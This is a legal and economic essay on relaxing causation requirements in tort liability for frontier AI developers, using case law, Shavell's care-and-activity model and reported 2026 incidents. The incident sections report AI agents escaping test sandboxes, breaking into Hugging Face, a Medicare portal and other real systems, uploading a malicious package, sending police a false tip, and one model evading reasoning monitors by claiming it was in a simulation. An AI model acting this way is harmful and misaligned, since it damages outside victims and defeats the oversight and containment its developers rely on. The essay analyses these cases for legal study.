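# Liability without proof of causation and the safety incentives of frontier AI developers

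## What does it mean to be liable without proof of causation?

Under tort law, a person who has suffered harm can sue whoever is responsible and collect compensation. Because companies know they may have to pay, tort law also gives them a reason to prevent harm. The victim ordinarily has to prove, among other things, causation, which means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act.

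Some legal regimes lighten the burden of proving causation. Under Brazil's doctrine of integral risk, a polluter cannot avoid liability by arguing that a storm or a third party caused the harm. The US Superfund statute can make the present owner of a contaminated site pay for its cleanup even if someone else contaminated it, and nuclear law directs claims after a reactor accident to the operator. The term "liability without proof of causation" covers rules like these, which presume, divide, narrow or drop the causal link between one defendant and one victim's harm. The name is somewhat misleading, because nearly all of these rules still require proof of some causal link.

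The same difficulty of proof arises with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) pointed out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. If victims cannot prove the link, developers do not pay, and the threat of damages gives them little incentive to be careful. Looser rules on causation might restore that incentive, but they might also weaken it if careful and careless firms end up paying alike.

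### What a victim normally has to prove

The basic claim in tort is negligence, or fault-based liability. The injurer pays only if it took less care than the law requires and that lapse caused the harm. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), a model instruction that judges read to juries, the victim must prove that the defendant was negligent, that the victim suffered harm, and that the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing it. Lawyers often count four elements, which *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. The jury instruction omits duty because the judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty of care.

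Causation has two parts. One is cause in fact, which usually depends on whether the victim would have suffered the same harm but for the defendant's act, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. California decisions collected in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025) require evidence that the defendant's conduct was "more likely than not" a cause. A mere possibility is not enough, and if the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant. A victim therefore recovers full damages if the probability of causation is 51 percent but nothing if it is 50 percent.

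The counterfactual can be hard to establish even when everyone agrees on what happened. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a defendant destroys a tugboat's life preserver, and later a crewman falls overboard and drowns. The defendant was plainly at fault, but the crewman's family may be unable to show that anyone would have thrown the life preserver in time and far enough to save him. In other cases the test gives an absurd answer. If two fires merge and destroy a house, and either would have been enough alone, neither counts as a cause, because the other would have burned the house anyway. Courts reject that result and hold whoever culpably set either fire liable. California's "substantial factor" wording exists partly to handle such cases.

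Legal cause, also called proximate cause, limits which consequences of their conduct defendants are liable for. Suppose a railway carelessly delays a train, and much later, far down the line, a flood hits it. The train would have missed the flood but for the delay, yet courts treat the timing as a coincidence and do not hold the railway liable for the damage.

In Anglo-American law, a defendant generally escapes liability if an extraordinary natural event came between its act and the harm, or if another person, acting freely and with serious culpability, intervened and caused the harm. Both excuses are narrow. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a defendant whose negligence was a substantial factor in causing the harm cannot avoid responsibility merely because some other person or event was also a substantial factor. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe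 a modern trend toward excusing a product's maker for criminal misuse only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies that publicly acknowledge the possibility of misuse would have trouble arguing that it was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, so the excuse can still succeed.

### Strict liability removes fault and keeps causation

Strict liability means that the injurer pays for harm it caused, however careful it was. Keeping wild animals is a standard example. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The victim must still prove that the defendant kept the animal, that the victim was harmed, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm. CALI's *Introduction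 to Strict Liability*, a torts textbook chapter, lists the elements as action, causation and harm. The defendant may still have some defences, such as the victim's own carelessness, which is why Open Casebook's *Absolute and Strict Liability* places strict liability between negligence and absolute liability.

Strict liability for blasting also requires proof of causation. The Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities*, another jury instruction, makes a blaster liable for injury "proximately caused by that activity regardless of the amount of care used". In the Dyer family's dispute with Maine Drilling, reproduced in the Open Casebook library of teaching materials, the court adopted strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities but sent the case back for further proceedings. The two sides still disagreed about whether the blasting had damaged the Dyers' property, and adopting strict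 liability did not resolve that question.

Strict liability does, however, require less proof of causation. California's jury instruction on negligence requires the defendant's negligence to have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, while its instruction on wild animals requires only that the animal was. Ramakrishnan's 2026 law review article, *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains why this matters for AI. Suppose a model gives someone physically dangerous advice, and the developer had carelessly skipped some safety tests. A victim who sues in negligence must show that the missing tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would then have held the model back or added safeguards. Scholars call this requirement tortious-aspect causation. Under strict liability, the victim need only show that the model caused the injury. Weil considers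 this an advantage of strict liability for AI developers. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already relax the requirement when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs.

Rhode Island Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped design, would impose strict liability, making developers liable without proof that they were careless. It covers cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a human did it, and neither the user nor an intermediary that modified the system intended the conduct or could have foreseen it. The victim would still have to show that the AI system did the wrongful thing and that harm followed, so the bill removes the need to prove fault but not causation.

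### Three questions about cause

Causation can involve several separate questions, and much of the confusion comes from treating them as one. Suppose a town's wells contain an industrial solvent. Did work at a nearby site contaminate the wells, or did the solvent come from elsewhere? If three firms used the site, did this firm's barrels make any difference? Did the water give this particular resident cancer, or would she have fallen ill anyway?

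A victim may have overwhelming evidence on one of these points and none on another. For example, they may be able to prove that a chemical is dangerous, but not who made it or whether it caused their illness. California's rules for pleading toxic exposure treat several of these points separately. According to decisions quoted by the Judicial Council of California, a plaintiff must allege that the toxins entered the body through the exposure, that each was a substantial factor in a specific illness, and that a named defendant made or supplied each one.

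Much the same questions arise with AI. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers and a patient dies that night, her family would ordinarily have to prove three things: that an AI system contributed to the attack, that it was this developer's model and the criminals would not have managed without it, and that she died because of the outage rather than the illness that brought her in. A rule that spares the family from proving the developer's part still leaves them to prove the other two. Most regimes called "without causation" similarly relax one requirement, usually proof of the firm's part, and keep the rest.

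### How the law relaxes the link

The mildest change is to remove a defence. Brazil's integral risk doctrine does this broadly, and the European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), does it more narrowly. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The victim must still connect the defect to the damage.

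A court can also presume causation unless the defendant disproves it. The classic American case is *Summers v. Tice* (1948), which the Supreme Court of California discusses at length in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Two hunters negligently fired in the plaintiff's direction, a shot hit his eye, and nobody could tell whose it was. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and since neither could, each was liable for the whole loss.

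The European Union directive uses presumptions more cautiously. By default, the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claimant proves the defect and the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect, the court presumes the causal link. The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical or scientific complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

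Judges sometimes reach a similar result without announcing a new rule. Ramakrishnan cites a 1962 federal appeals decision about a captain who chose not to try to rescue a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could show that a search would probably have saved him, but the court made the defendant pay full damages anyway. Like Summers, this was a negligence case, so the plaintiff still had to prove fault. A legal system can relax the causation requirement without dropping the fault requirement, and vice versa.

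Dividing the loss is a bigger departure. In *Sindell*, the plaintiff's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriage. The drug could cause cancer in daughters a decade or more after birth. About 200 companies had made it to the same formula, and neither side could identify the maker of the pills the mother took. The hunters' rule did not fit because it was possible that none of the five companies in the appeal had made them. By four votes to three, the Supreme Court of California adopted market-share liability instead. If the plaintiff sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each would pay a part of the judgment equal to its share of sales, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it started production after the plaintiff's birth.

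A maker with 30 percent of the market would thus pay 30 percent of each judgment, including judgments for women whose mothers never took its product. The majority reasoned that the maker's total payments across all the cases should roughly match the harm its own pills caused. The plaintiff was still suing over an injury that DES had caused, so the court relaxed only the requirement that she prove which firm made the pills her mother took.

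Proportional liability can do the same when it is unclear which victims the defendant harmed. If pollution raises a town's yearly cancer cases from 60 to 100, then on those figures alone there is a 40 percent chance that the pollution caused any given patient's illness. All 100 patients would lose under the "more likely than not" standard, but under proportional liability each recovers 40 percent of their loss. The polluter then pays the equivalent of 40 full cases, which is the harm it did.

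The dissenters in *Sindell* objected that a company might now have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. They thought the majority had discarded more than a century of law that required a match between a particular defendant's conduct and a particular plaintiff's harm. How serious that objection is depends on why tort law requires causation. On one view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, tort law does corrective justice. Whoever wrongfully harms someone must repair the harm, and a payment from someone who did not cause it corrects nothing. Legal economists see liability mainly as a way to influence future conduct, and many have urged courts to count anything that raises the probability of harm as a cause. A firm that sold 30 percent of a dangerous drug raised that probability by a measurable amount, so on the economists' view market-share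 liability still requires causation but defines it differently. Since the case for relaxing causation in AI rests largely on safety incentives, the dissenters' objection has less force there, though a developer ordered to pay for harm from a rival's model would probably still object.

Other rules base liability on a shared risk or on a status. In *Hall v. Du Pont* (1972), a federal court in New York considered the claims of 13 children injured by blasting caps in 12 separate accidents. The defendants were six manufacturers, which made up practically the whole American industry, and their trade association. The manufacturers had a common practice of putting no warning on individual caps and had left some safety work to the association, so the court found that they could have controlled the risk jointly. If the children proved that one of the six had probably made the caps, each company would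 have to disprove its own role. The court added that a rule fair to five or ten producers might be unreasonable for a scattered industry, and the *Sindell* court declined to extend the rule to 200 drug makers. Frontier AI has only a handful of leading companies, so it is closer in size to the blasting cap industry, but the reasoning in *Hall* also depended on the shared safety work.

Status rules impose liability based on the defendant's position rather than its conduct. Superfund's liability for site owners is the best-known example. Under the European Union directive, a distributor can become liable for a defective product if no responsible company in the Union can be identified and the distributor fails, within a month of the victim's request, to name one or its own supplier. The distributor's role in creating the defect is irrelevant, but the victim still has to show that the defect caused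 the damage. Channelling in nuclear law likewise determines who is liable, but not whether the accident caused a given illness.

A compensation fund goes furthest, because it pays victims without a lawsuit against any one injurer, so nobody has to establish which firm caused the harm. The same directive lets member states use or create such schemes, preferably without public money, for people who cannot collect because no company is liable or because the liable ones are insolvent or have ceased to exist. Administrators still need some test of who qualifies, and under the directive the money is for people whose damage was caused by a defective product.

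## Which harms from frontier AI would be hard to trace to one developer?

Looser rules on causation help only victims who can't get compensation because they can't prove causation, and with AI that depends on the kind of harm. A company hacked by an AI system may have a full record of the attack and still lose in court because it cannot prove that the developer was careless. The victim of a scam written by a chatbot usually cannot tell which developer made the chatbot.

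### Agents that leave logs

In 2026 several developers admitted that their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, had broken into other organisations' computers. On 19 June an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards used on the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it hacked a Medicare statistics portal belonging to another, Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September, twelve weeks after the attack. OpenAI told the agency it had found no sign that the agent reached patient records.

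Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, did notice the intrusion by OpenAI's models. OpenAI had been testing several models' hacking skills in an environment with a single link to outside software. According to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's note to its clients, the models found a flaw in that link on 9 July and broke into Hugging Face two days later. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not say its models were responsible until days later. OpenAI itself had not known for a week, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

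Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents that Anthropic found by searching 141,006 of its own test runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. The search missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which staff found in August.

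Once a developer has disclosed an intrusion like these, causation is fairly easy to prove, because the logs show that an AI system did it, whose system it was and which machines it entered. Before disclosure, the victim has almost no evidence, and looser rules on causation would not help much. In the DES litigation, everyone knew which drug was at issue and roughly who had made it, whereas a hack of unknown origin may have been carried out by a human.

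These victims lacked notice. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* pointed out that California's frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. On 9 October, after Anthropic revealed that another agent had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately. According to Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, the task force did not specify the consequences for developers that fail to do so.

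Fault is harder to prove here than causation. Lawsuits over such breaches would most likely rest on negligence, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, and a developer could reply that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios for *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Negligence is harder to establish than strict liability, especially while the industry is still working out which safety practices are reasonable.

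Proving a breach of duty may not be very hard, though. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case in which failing to equip a tugboat with a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugs commonly went without one. By that logic, a developer could not defend poor containment by showing that its rivals' containment was just as poor. OpenAI also had a warning two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted it that agents were using an improvised message board to move through its network, and on-call staff decided not to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

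A court hearing a negligence claim must also ask whether the missing precaution would have made a difference. The answer is often guesswork, but an AI developer can rerun the event. In September Anthropic restarted its models from various points in the recorded attacks, changed the evidence in front of them and checked whether they carried on. It also tested its safeguards against the three intrusions it had disclosed in July. The hacking filters on one of its public models would have blocked all three. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation. A plaintiff who blamed Anthropic for testing without the filters would therefore have good evidence of causation, but a claim about the lack of reasoning monitors would be weak for that attack. Both claims would depend on the company's own experiments,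 since outsiders cannot run them without its transcripts and models. Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, access for an investigation.

### The hacking statute requires intent

Hacked companies might instead sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. It makes unauthorised access a crime and lets anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation sue, but it requires a guilty state of mind. Cohen and colleagues wrote that, as of August, no court had decided how to measure intent when an AI system carried out the intrusion.

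Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advice to clients, treats intent as a matter of degree. If a user tells an agent to hack someone, the user has the intent and the agent is a tool. If the user gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask whether the break-in was foreseeable enough to count as knowing. Intent is hardest to prove when neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated what the agent did. Even then, a company could face liability if it ignored warnings, switched off safety controls or deliberately avoided finding out what its agents were doing. The 2026 tests don't fit neatly into this scheme, because the developers had told the models to break into something, but not into these victims' systems.

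Cohen and colleagues think one provision could apply. It covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the internet could be reckless. But recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, while the access must still be intentional, which is in doubt when an agent escapes.

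Their two precedents have the same weakness, because in both cases people deliberately released the software, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant to keep their models contained. One is the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. The other is a civil case in which a court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent after a Porsche software update caused unintended damage.

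The closest thing to a test case so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon objected to Perplexity's AI browser, which logged in to customers' accounts with their permission and shopped for them, even after Amazon had told it to stop. A trial court granted an injunction, but on 5 August an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed under the hacking statute. Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) explains that, on those facts, the user accessed the site, not the AI tool. If courts extended that reasoning to OpenAI's tests, OpenAI would arguably be the user, since it set the task and no customer was involved. Courts would still have to decide whether OpenAI had accessed Hugging Face intentionally. Hugging Face is unlikely to sue, because its chief executive has said he has no plans to. More than a dozen state attorneys general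 have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the breach, so a government suit remains possible.

Australian prosecutors would face a similar problem over the Medicare portal. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie said that an agent cannot have intent or knowledge because it has no legal personality, and that proving the company had either would be very difficult if it did not direct or foresee what the agent did. Gabriel Weil has warned that an agent might do what would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. That seems right if the developer took reasonable care, but a careless developer could still face a negligence claim.

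Relaxing the requirement to prove causation would not help with claims that also require proof of a mental state, but some bills address that problem directly. Rhode Island's, for example, would have courts presume that the AI had whatever mental state the claim requires, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

### Criminals who might have managed anyway

Causation is much harder to prove when a person misuses a model. Suppose a thief uses a chatbot to help break into a shop's computers and steals its customer records. If the police seize the thief's laptop, or the developer spots the account, the shop may learn that the thief used AI, but the shop still has to show that the thief would have failed without the model.

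Suppose a thief uses an AI model to help steal from a shop, and the theft had a 40 percent chance of success without the model and 60 percent with it. If the theft succeeds, there is a one-in-three chance that the model made the difference, because 40 of every 60 such thefts would have succeeded anyway. The shop would lose its case against the developer, since under the "more likely than not" standard the model must more than double the thief's chance of success. Nobody can measure those chances for a single crime. The best evidence would be the developer's own tests of how much its model helps an attacker, along with the thief's chat history, and the shop has neither.

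As models do more of the work, developers' arguments about causation will change. Shumaker, a law firm, discusses an intrusion campaign in which Claude carried out most of the steps while humans approved each stage. It is hard to believe that the criminals would have done as well without AI, but they might have with a rival's model. Courts may not accept the availability of a rival's model as a defense, just as they do not let a person who set one of two merging fires escape liability by blaming the other fire.

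Fault would also be hard to prove. Shumaker expects disputes over whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether the developer's controls were good enough. Even if the victim proved both points, they might have to show that better controls would have stopped the criminal rather than led them to use another model. Earlier research described by Stanford HAI found further obstacles, including free-speech protections and Section 230, a federal law that can give some defendants immunity, but that research assumed that models do not take actions on their own.

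### Several models and several firms

Axios reported on a man in Australia who wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and took the place away from another customer. The person who lost the place knows what happened and what they lost, but it is unclear which company's contribution mattered, since one firm may have made the model, a second hosted it and a third customised the agent. The firm that ran the agent probably has the logs. If the model was open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, modify and run it, its original developer may have no record of the incident. If that developer was careless, it would have been in training or releasing the model, perhaps long before anyone built the agent.

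If several firms contributed to a harm, existing law works reasonably well, because one firm's part does not excuse another's and they mostly argue about who pays how much. The intrusions by Anthropic's models happened because Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that built the tests, misunderstood each other about whether the test machines had internet access. Meta blames Irregular for a similar intrusion by one of its own models. Courts have also shown some willingness to look beyond the business that used the AI. In a case about hiring software, a US court reasoned that the vendor, Workday, could be directly liable because its tools functioned as the employers' agent, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*. California's Assembly Bill 316 stops defendants from blaming the AI, but they can still argue that their conduct did not cause the injury or that others share responsibility.

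The case is harder when a single model caused the harm and nobody can tell which one. This resembles the DES litigation, but market-share liability would be awkward to apply. All the DES pills had the same formula, while models differ in how readily they help with a crime. Developers also give many open-weight models away, so there may be no sales from which to calculate market shares.

Investigators sometimes identify the models involved only by luck. According to the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI models* page, OpenAI reportedly uncovered a Chinese surveillance tool, apparently built on Meta's open model Llama, when a developer used OpenAI's technology to debug the code. Anyone the tool harmed would be dealing with both Meta, whose model probably ran it, and OpenAI, whose model helped debug it.

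### Harm spread over many people

About a dozen lawsuits allege that ChatGPT contributed to deaths, mental distress or a public nuisance. In such cases it is usually clear which chatbot the person used, and the user's account and the developer's servers may both hold the conversations. It is harder to establish whether the person would have died or fallen ill anyway, because a transcript doesn't show what they would have done without the chatbot.

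Plaintiffs may find it easier to avoid having to prove fault. Several families of minors who died are arguing that chatbots are defective products, as Anderson Kill describes. Strict liability could then apply if courts accept that software is a product. Causation is simpler when the output is itself the injury, as with the deepfake images at issue in *St. Clair v. X.AI*, which Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies* (2026) discusses.

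A fraud victim knows exactly how much money was lost but cannot tell whether a model wrote the scam email, let alone whose model. Many losses are also too small to justify a lawsuit. The evidence is scattered among the fraudsters, their victims' banks and the developers, who may not know which of their users are fraudsters. Statistics might one day show that AI had increased the total amount of fraud, but, as with the polluted town's cancer cases, they could not identify the additional victims. Most victims would never get to argue about fault. Proportional liability or a compensation fund could make a real difference for this kind of harm.

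### When there is no court to sue in

*Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites an Axios report that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning for a large AI-caused disaster, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Courts would probably survive such an attack, but the logs needed to trace it might not, and the damage could exceed what the developer could pay. In a worse catastrophe, it might be obvious which AI was responsible, but no court would be left to hear the case. Proof of fault or causation would then be irrelevant, and liability could have influenced the developer's behaviour only through what it had expected to pay before the catastrophe.

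Weil proposes that when an AI system does a little harm but could easily have done far more, courts make its developer pay punitive damages on top of compensation, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* explains. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded might qualify. It reached 15 systems before the software library's own security tools removed it, and the logs make its harm easy to trace. The two sides would instead argue over how much worse the harm could have been, and most of the evidence on that would come from the developer.

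## How do fault and strict liability compare when the cause is known?

Some AI accidents are easy to trace, as the 2026 break-ins were once the developers searched their logs. Even if every accident were this easy to trace and the responsible firm could always pay, the choice between fault-based and strict liability would still matter, because the two rules give the firm different incentives. Economists compare the rules with a simple model.

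### How much care to take

In the model, a firm decides how much to spend on care, x. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but by less with each extra dollar. An accident causes harm H, so the expected harm is p(x)H. The socially optimal level of care minimises the total cost, x + p(x)H.

Suppose a developer's AI model might cause one serious accident a year, with harm of $1,000 million. The developer has three options, shown here in millions of dollars a year. The last column applies if the court sets due care, the least care the law will accept, at $20 million a year.

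| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Firm's cost under strict liability | Firm's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 5% | 50 | 70 | 70 | 20 |
| 60 | 3% | 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

Spending 20 on care is best for society. Raising that to 60 would cost another 40 and prevent only another 20 of expected harm, so the best level of care still leaves a 5 percent chance of an accident.

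Both rules lead the firm to spend 20 on care. Under strict liability it pays for the care and for all the harm, so its costs are the same as society's. Under negligence it owes nothing if it spends 20, but spending less would expose it to full damages. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, credits Brown with the first general proof of this result, in 1973. The remaining 50 of expected harm falls on the firm under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

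### Whether to go ahead at all

That difference affects which projects a firm takes on. Suppose a project with these costs and risks is worth 50 to the firm before care and damages. Under negligence, the firm spends 20 on care, keeps 30 and goes ahead, even though society loses 20. Under strict liability, the firm would pay the full 70 for care and damages, so it drops the project. A project worth 90 would go ahead under either rule.

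Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, proved the general version. Negligence controls how safely a firm does something (its care) but not how much of it the firm does (its activity level). Under negligence, careful drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, so liability gives them no reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to drive. Similarly, if a careful taxi company never pays for accidents, its fares leave out the cost of those accidents and passengers take too many rides.

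The effect grows with the number of projects. Suppose a developer is considering four releases that are worth 100, 80, 50 and 30 to it, each with the costs and risks in the table. Under strict liability it makes only the first two, and society gains 40. Under negligence it makes all four, because each is worth more than the 20 the developer spends on care, and society loses 20. But if reasonable care removed nearly all the risk, the two rules would give nearly the same result. The case for strict liability is therefore strongest for activities that stay dangerous even when people do them carefully.

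A court could in principle treat the level of activity as part of due care, but then it would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive or how much an industry ought to produce. Although a court might well find that releasing a particular untested AI model was careless, it would struggle to say how many models a company should release in a year.

Shavell's result is less clear-cut when victims can also reduce the risk. If the injurer pays for everything, careful victims have no reason to limit their exposure, and if victims bear the losses, careful injurers have no reason to limit their activity. Shavell showed that no liability rule based on care and losses can solve both problems, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. Strict liability is the better compromise when limiting the injurer's activity matters more than limiting the victim's. This helps explain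 why the law applies it to blasting and wild animals, whose victims are usually going about their ordinary lives. A hospital or government agency hacked by an AI agent is in a similar position, since it can secure its computers but cannot reasonably stop using them.

Chatbot users are different because they are customers. If they understand the risks, they will consider them when deciding whether to pay, and negligence works as well as strict liability. If they underestimate the risks, they will use the product too much under negligence, whereas under strict liability the price includes the expected harm. Even strict liability fails to correct the problem for deaths, since no payment compensates the person who died.

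### What a court has to know

Strict liability is easier for courts to apply because, once the cause is clear, they need only measure the harm. Under negligence, they must also determine how much care the firm took and how much it should have taken, which requires knowing how accident risk responds to spending on care. Courts cannot require precautions they cannot observe, so firms have too little reason to take them. Shavell's examples include how often a driver checks the mirror and, for firms, how much research they do on safety technology.

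Under a fault rule, a court's mistake about due care can raise society's costs. In the example, if the court thinks no precautions are necessary, the firm spends nothing, and society's costs rise from 70 to 100. If the court requires the firm to spend 60, the firm complies, because the alternative is to spend 20 and pay an expected 50 in damages. Society's costs are then 90. If the court requires 80, the firm spends 20 and pays for every accident, as it would under strict liability.

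Unpredictable courts usually make firms too careful. Suppose a firm spends 20 on care, but judges wrongly find it careless in one case out of five. Its expected damages are 10 a year, and it would pay up to that amount for anything that made it look more careful, including paperwork that prevented no accidents. Shavell found the same tendency in general, provided courts' errors are not too widely scattered.

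Shavell concluded that either strict liability or the fault rule could cost more to administer. Strict liability produces more claims, because even careful firms owe damages, but each claim is simpler because the court does not have to decide whether the firm was careful. The difference in cost could matter, since he cited estimates that the American system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive.

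### Reasonable care when nobody knows what works

Courts have little precedent for judging AI developers. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues knew of little if any case law on companies that develop general-purpose models. Courts have since begun to hear such cases, but Ramakrishnan still considers negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies. Lawyers have also struggled to build negligence claims against software developers because the standard of care is hard to define, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*.

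Courts could borrow a standard of care from voluntary guidelines. Kierans and colleagues argue that such guidelines, including the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, may already carry legal weight in American courts. Such a framework could help show that a developer had skipped a sensible test. It would not show how much the test would have lowered the risk, which is the p(x) a court needs to set due care correctly.

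In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on people who are not party to the sale of the product, so its price leaves those risks out. Strict liability would make developers bear the risks and leave them to find the cheapest ways to reduce them. Weil told Filan in a podcast interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that the government would not need to know which safety measures work. Under strict liability, a developer unsure about a model might, for example, wait six months for better tools for examining its inner workings. Under negligence, it would have less reason to wait if it expected a court to accept the tests it had already run.

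Weil also argues that negligence requires only well-established precautions, so only strict liability rewards developers for discovering new ones. This is slightly too strong, because courts can demand more than an industry's usual practice, as they did with the tugboat radios, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that negligence can push firms beyond what regulations require. But a court can hardly find a developer negligent for failing to use a technique nobody has invented.

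The argument for strict liability depends on being able to trace harm. Weil prefers a tax for climate change because the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide is fairly easy to estimate but almost impossible to trace to one emitter. Weil expects AI harm to be more concentrated and easier to trace. This expectation fits the 2026 break-ins but not scam emails, for which strict liability alone would change little.

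### Benefits for people who pay nothing

Weil claims that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. In the model, that is true only if the firm collects all the benefits. Suppose the project worth 50 to the firm also brings benefits of 40 to others, such as people who use free software that the AI helped write. Society would gain 20 overall from the project, but strict liability would still stop it, while negligence would let it go ahead.

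Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence rests partly on this point. A model might teach programming so well that a beginner learns enough to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. Or a university might carelessly adapt a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient might get the wrong diagnosis. If the original developer had to pay in such cases, it might stop offering the tutor or licensing its model to universities. Ramakrishnan adds that a general-purpose model can be misused in so many ways that developers would find it hard to insure against the misuse. For a similar reason, courts have hesitated to hold makers of sound components liable for other firms' defective products.

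Weil answers that the government should pay for such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of 40 would be enough for the project to go ahead under strict liability. Excusing the firm from damages also acts as a subsidy, worth 50, which is the expected harm. Weil is right that this subsidy is badly aimed, since it would be worth even more to a riskier project that did no more good. But a precise subsidy would be hard to design, because officials would have to estimate the benefits of a product whose uses nobody can list in advance, which is about as hard as estimating its risks.

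A narrower rule would avoid some of these losses. Rhode Island's bill excludes conduct that the user intended, so the developer of the programming tutor would not have to pay for the theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill that would apply strict liability only when a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, would not require proof of negligence because the evidence about design, training and safety decisions is kept inside the developers' labs. Its bill would not cover the theft of a single wallet, but it would cover harm so large that a developer might be unable to pay for it.

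### Should tort law only fill the gaps in regulation?

Van der Merwe and colleagues give tort law "an important, albeit subsidiary, role". They argue that it can fill the gap until governments regulate frontier AI and support regulation afterwards, but they would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one. Tort cases can take years or even decades, and most claims settle before a court rules, so precedents accumulate slowly.

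They also worry about developers that misjudge their own risks. In the example, a firm that wrongly believes its chance of an accident without precautions is 1 percent expects to pay only 10 a year in damages, so it will not spend 20 on care under either liability rule. A regulator could order it to. Such firms would also be the most eager to release their models.

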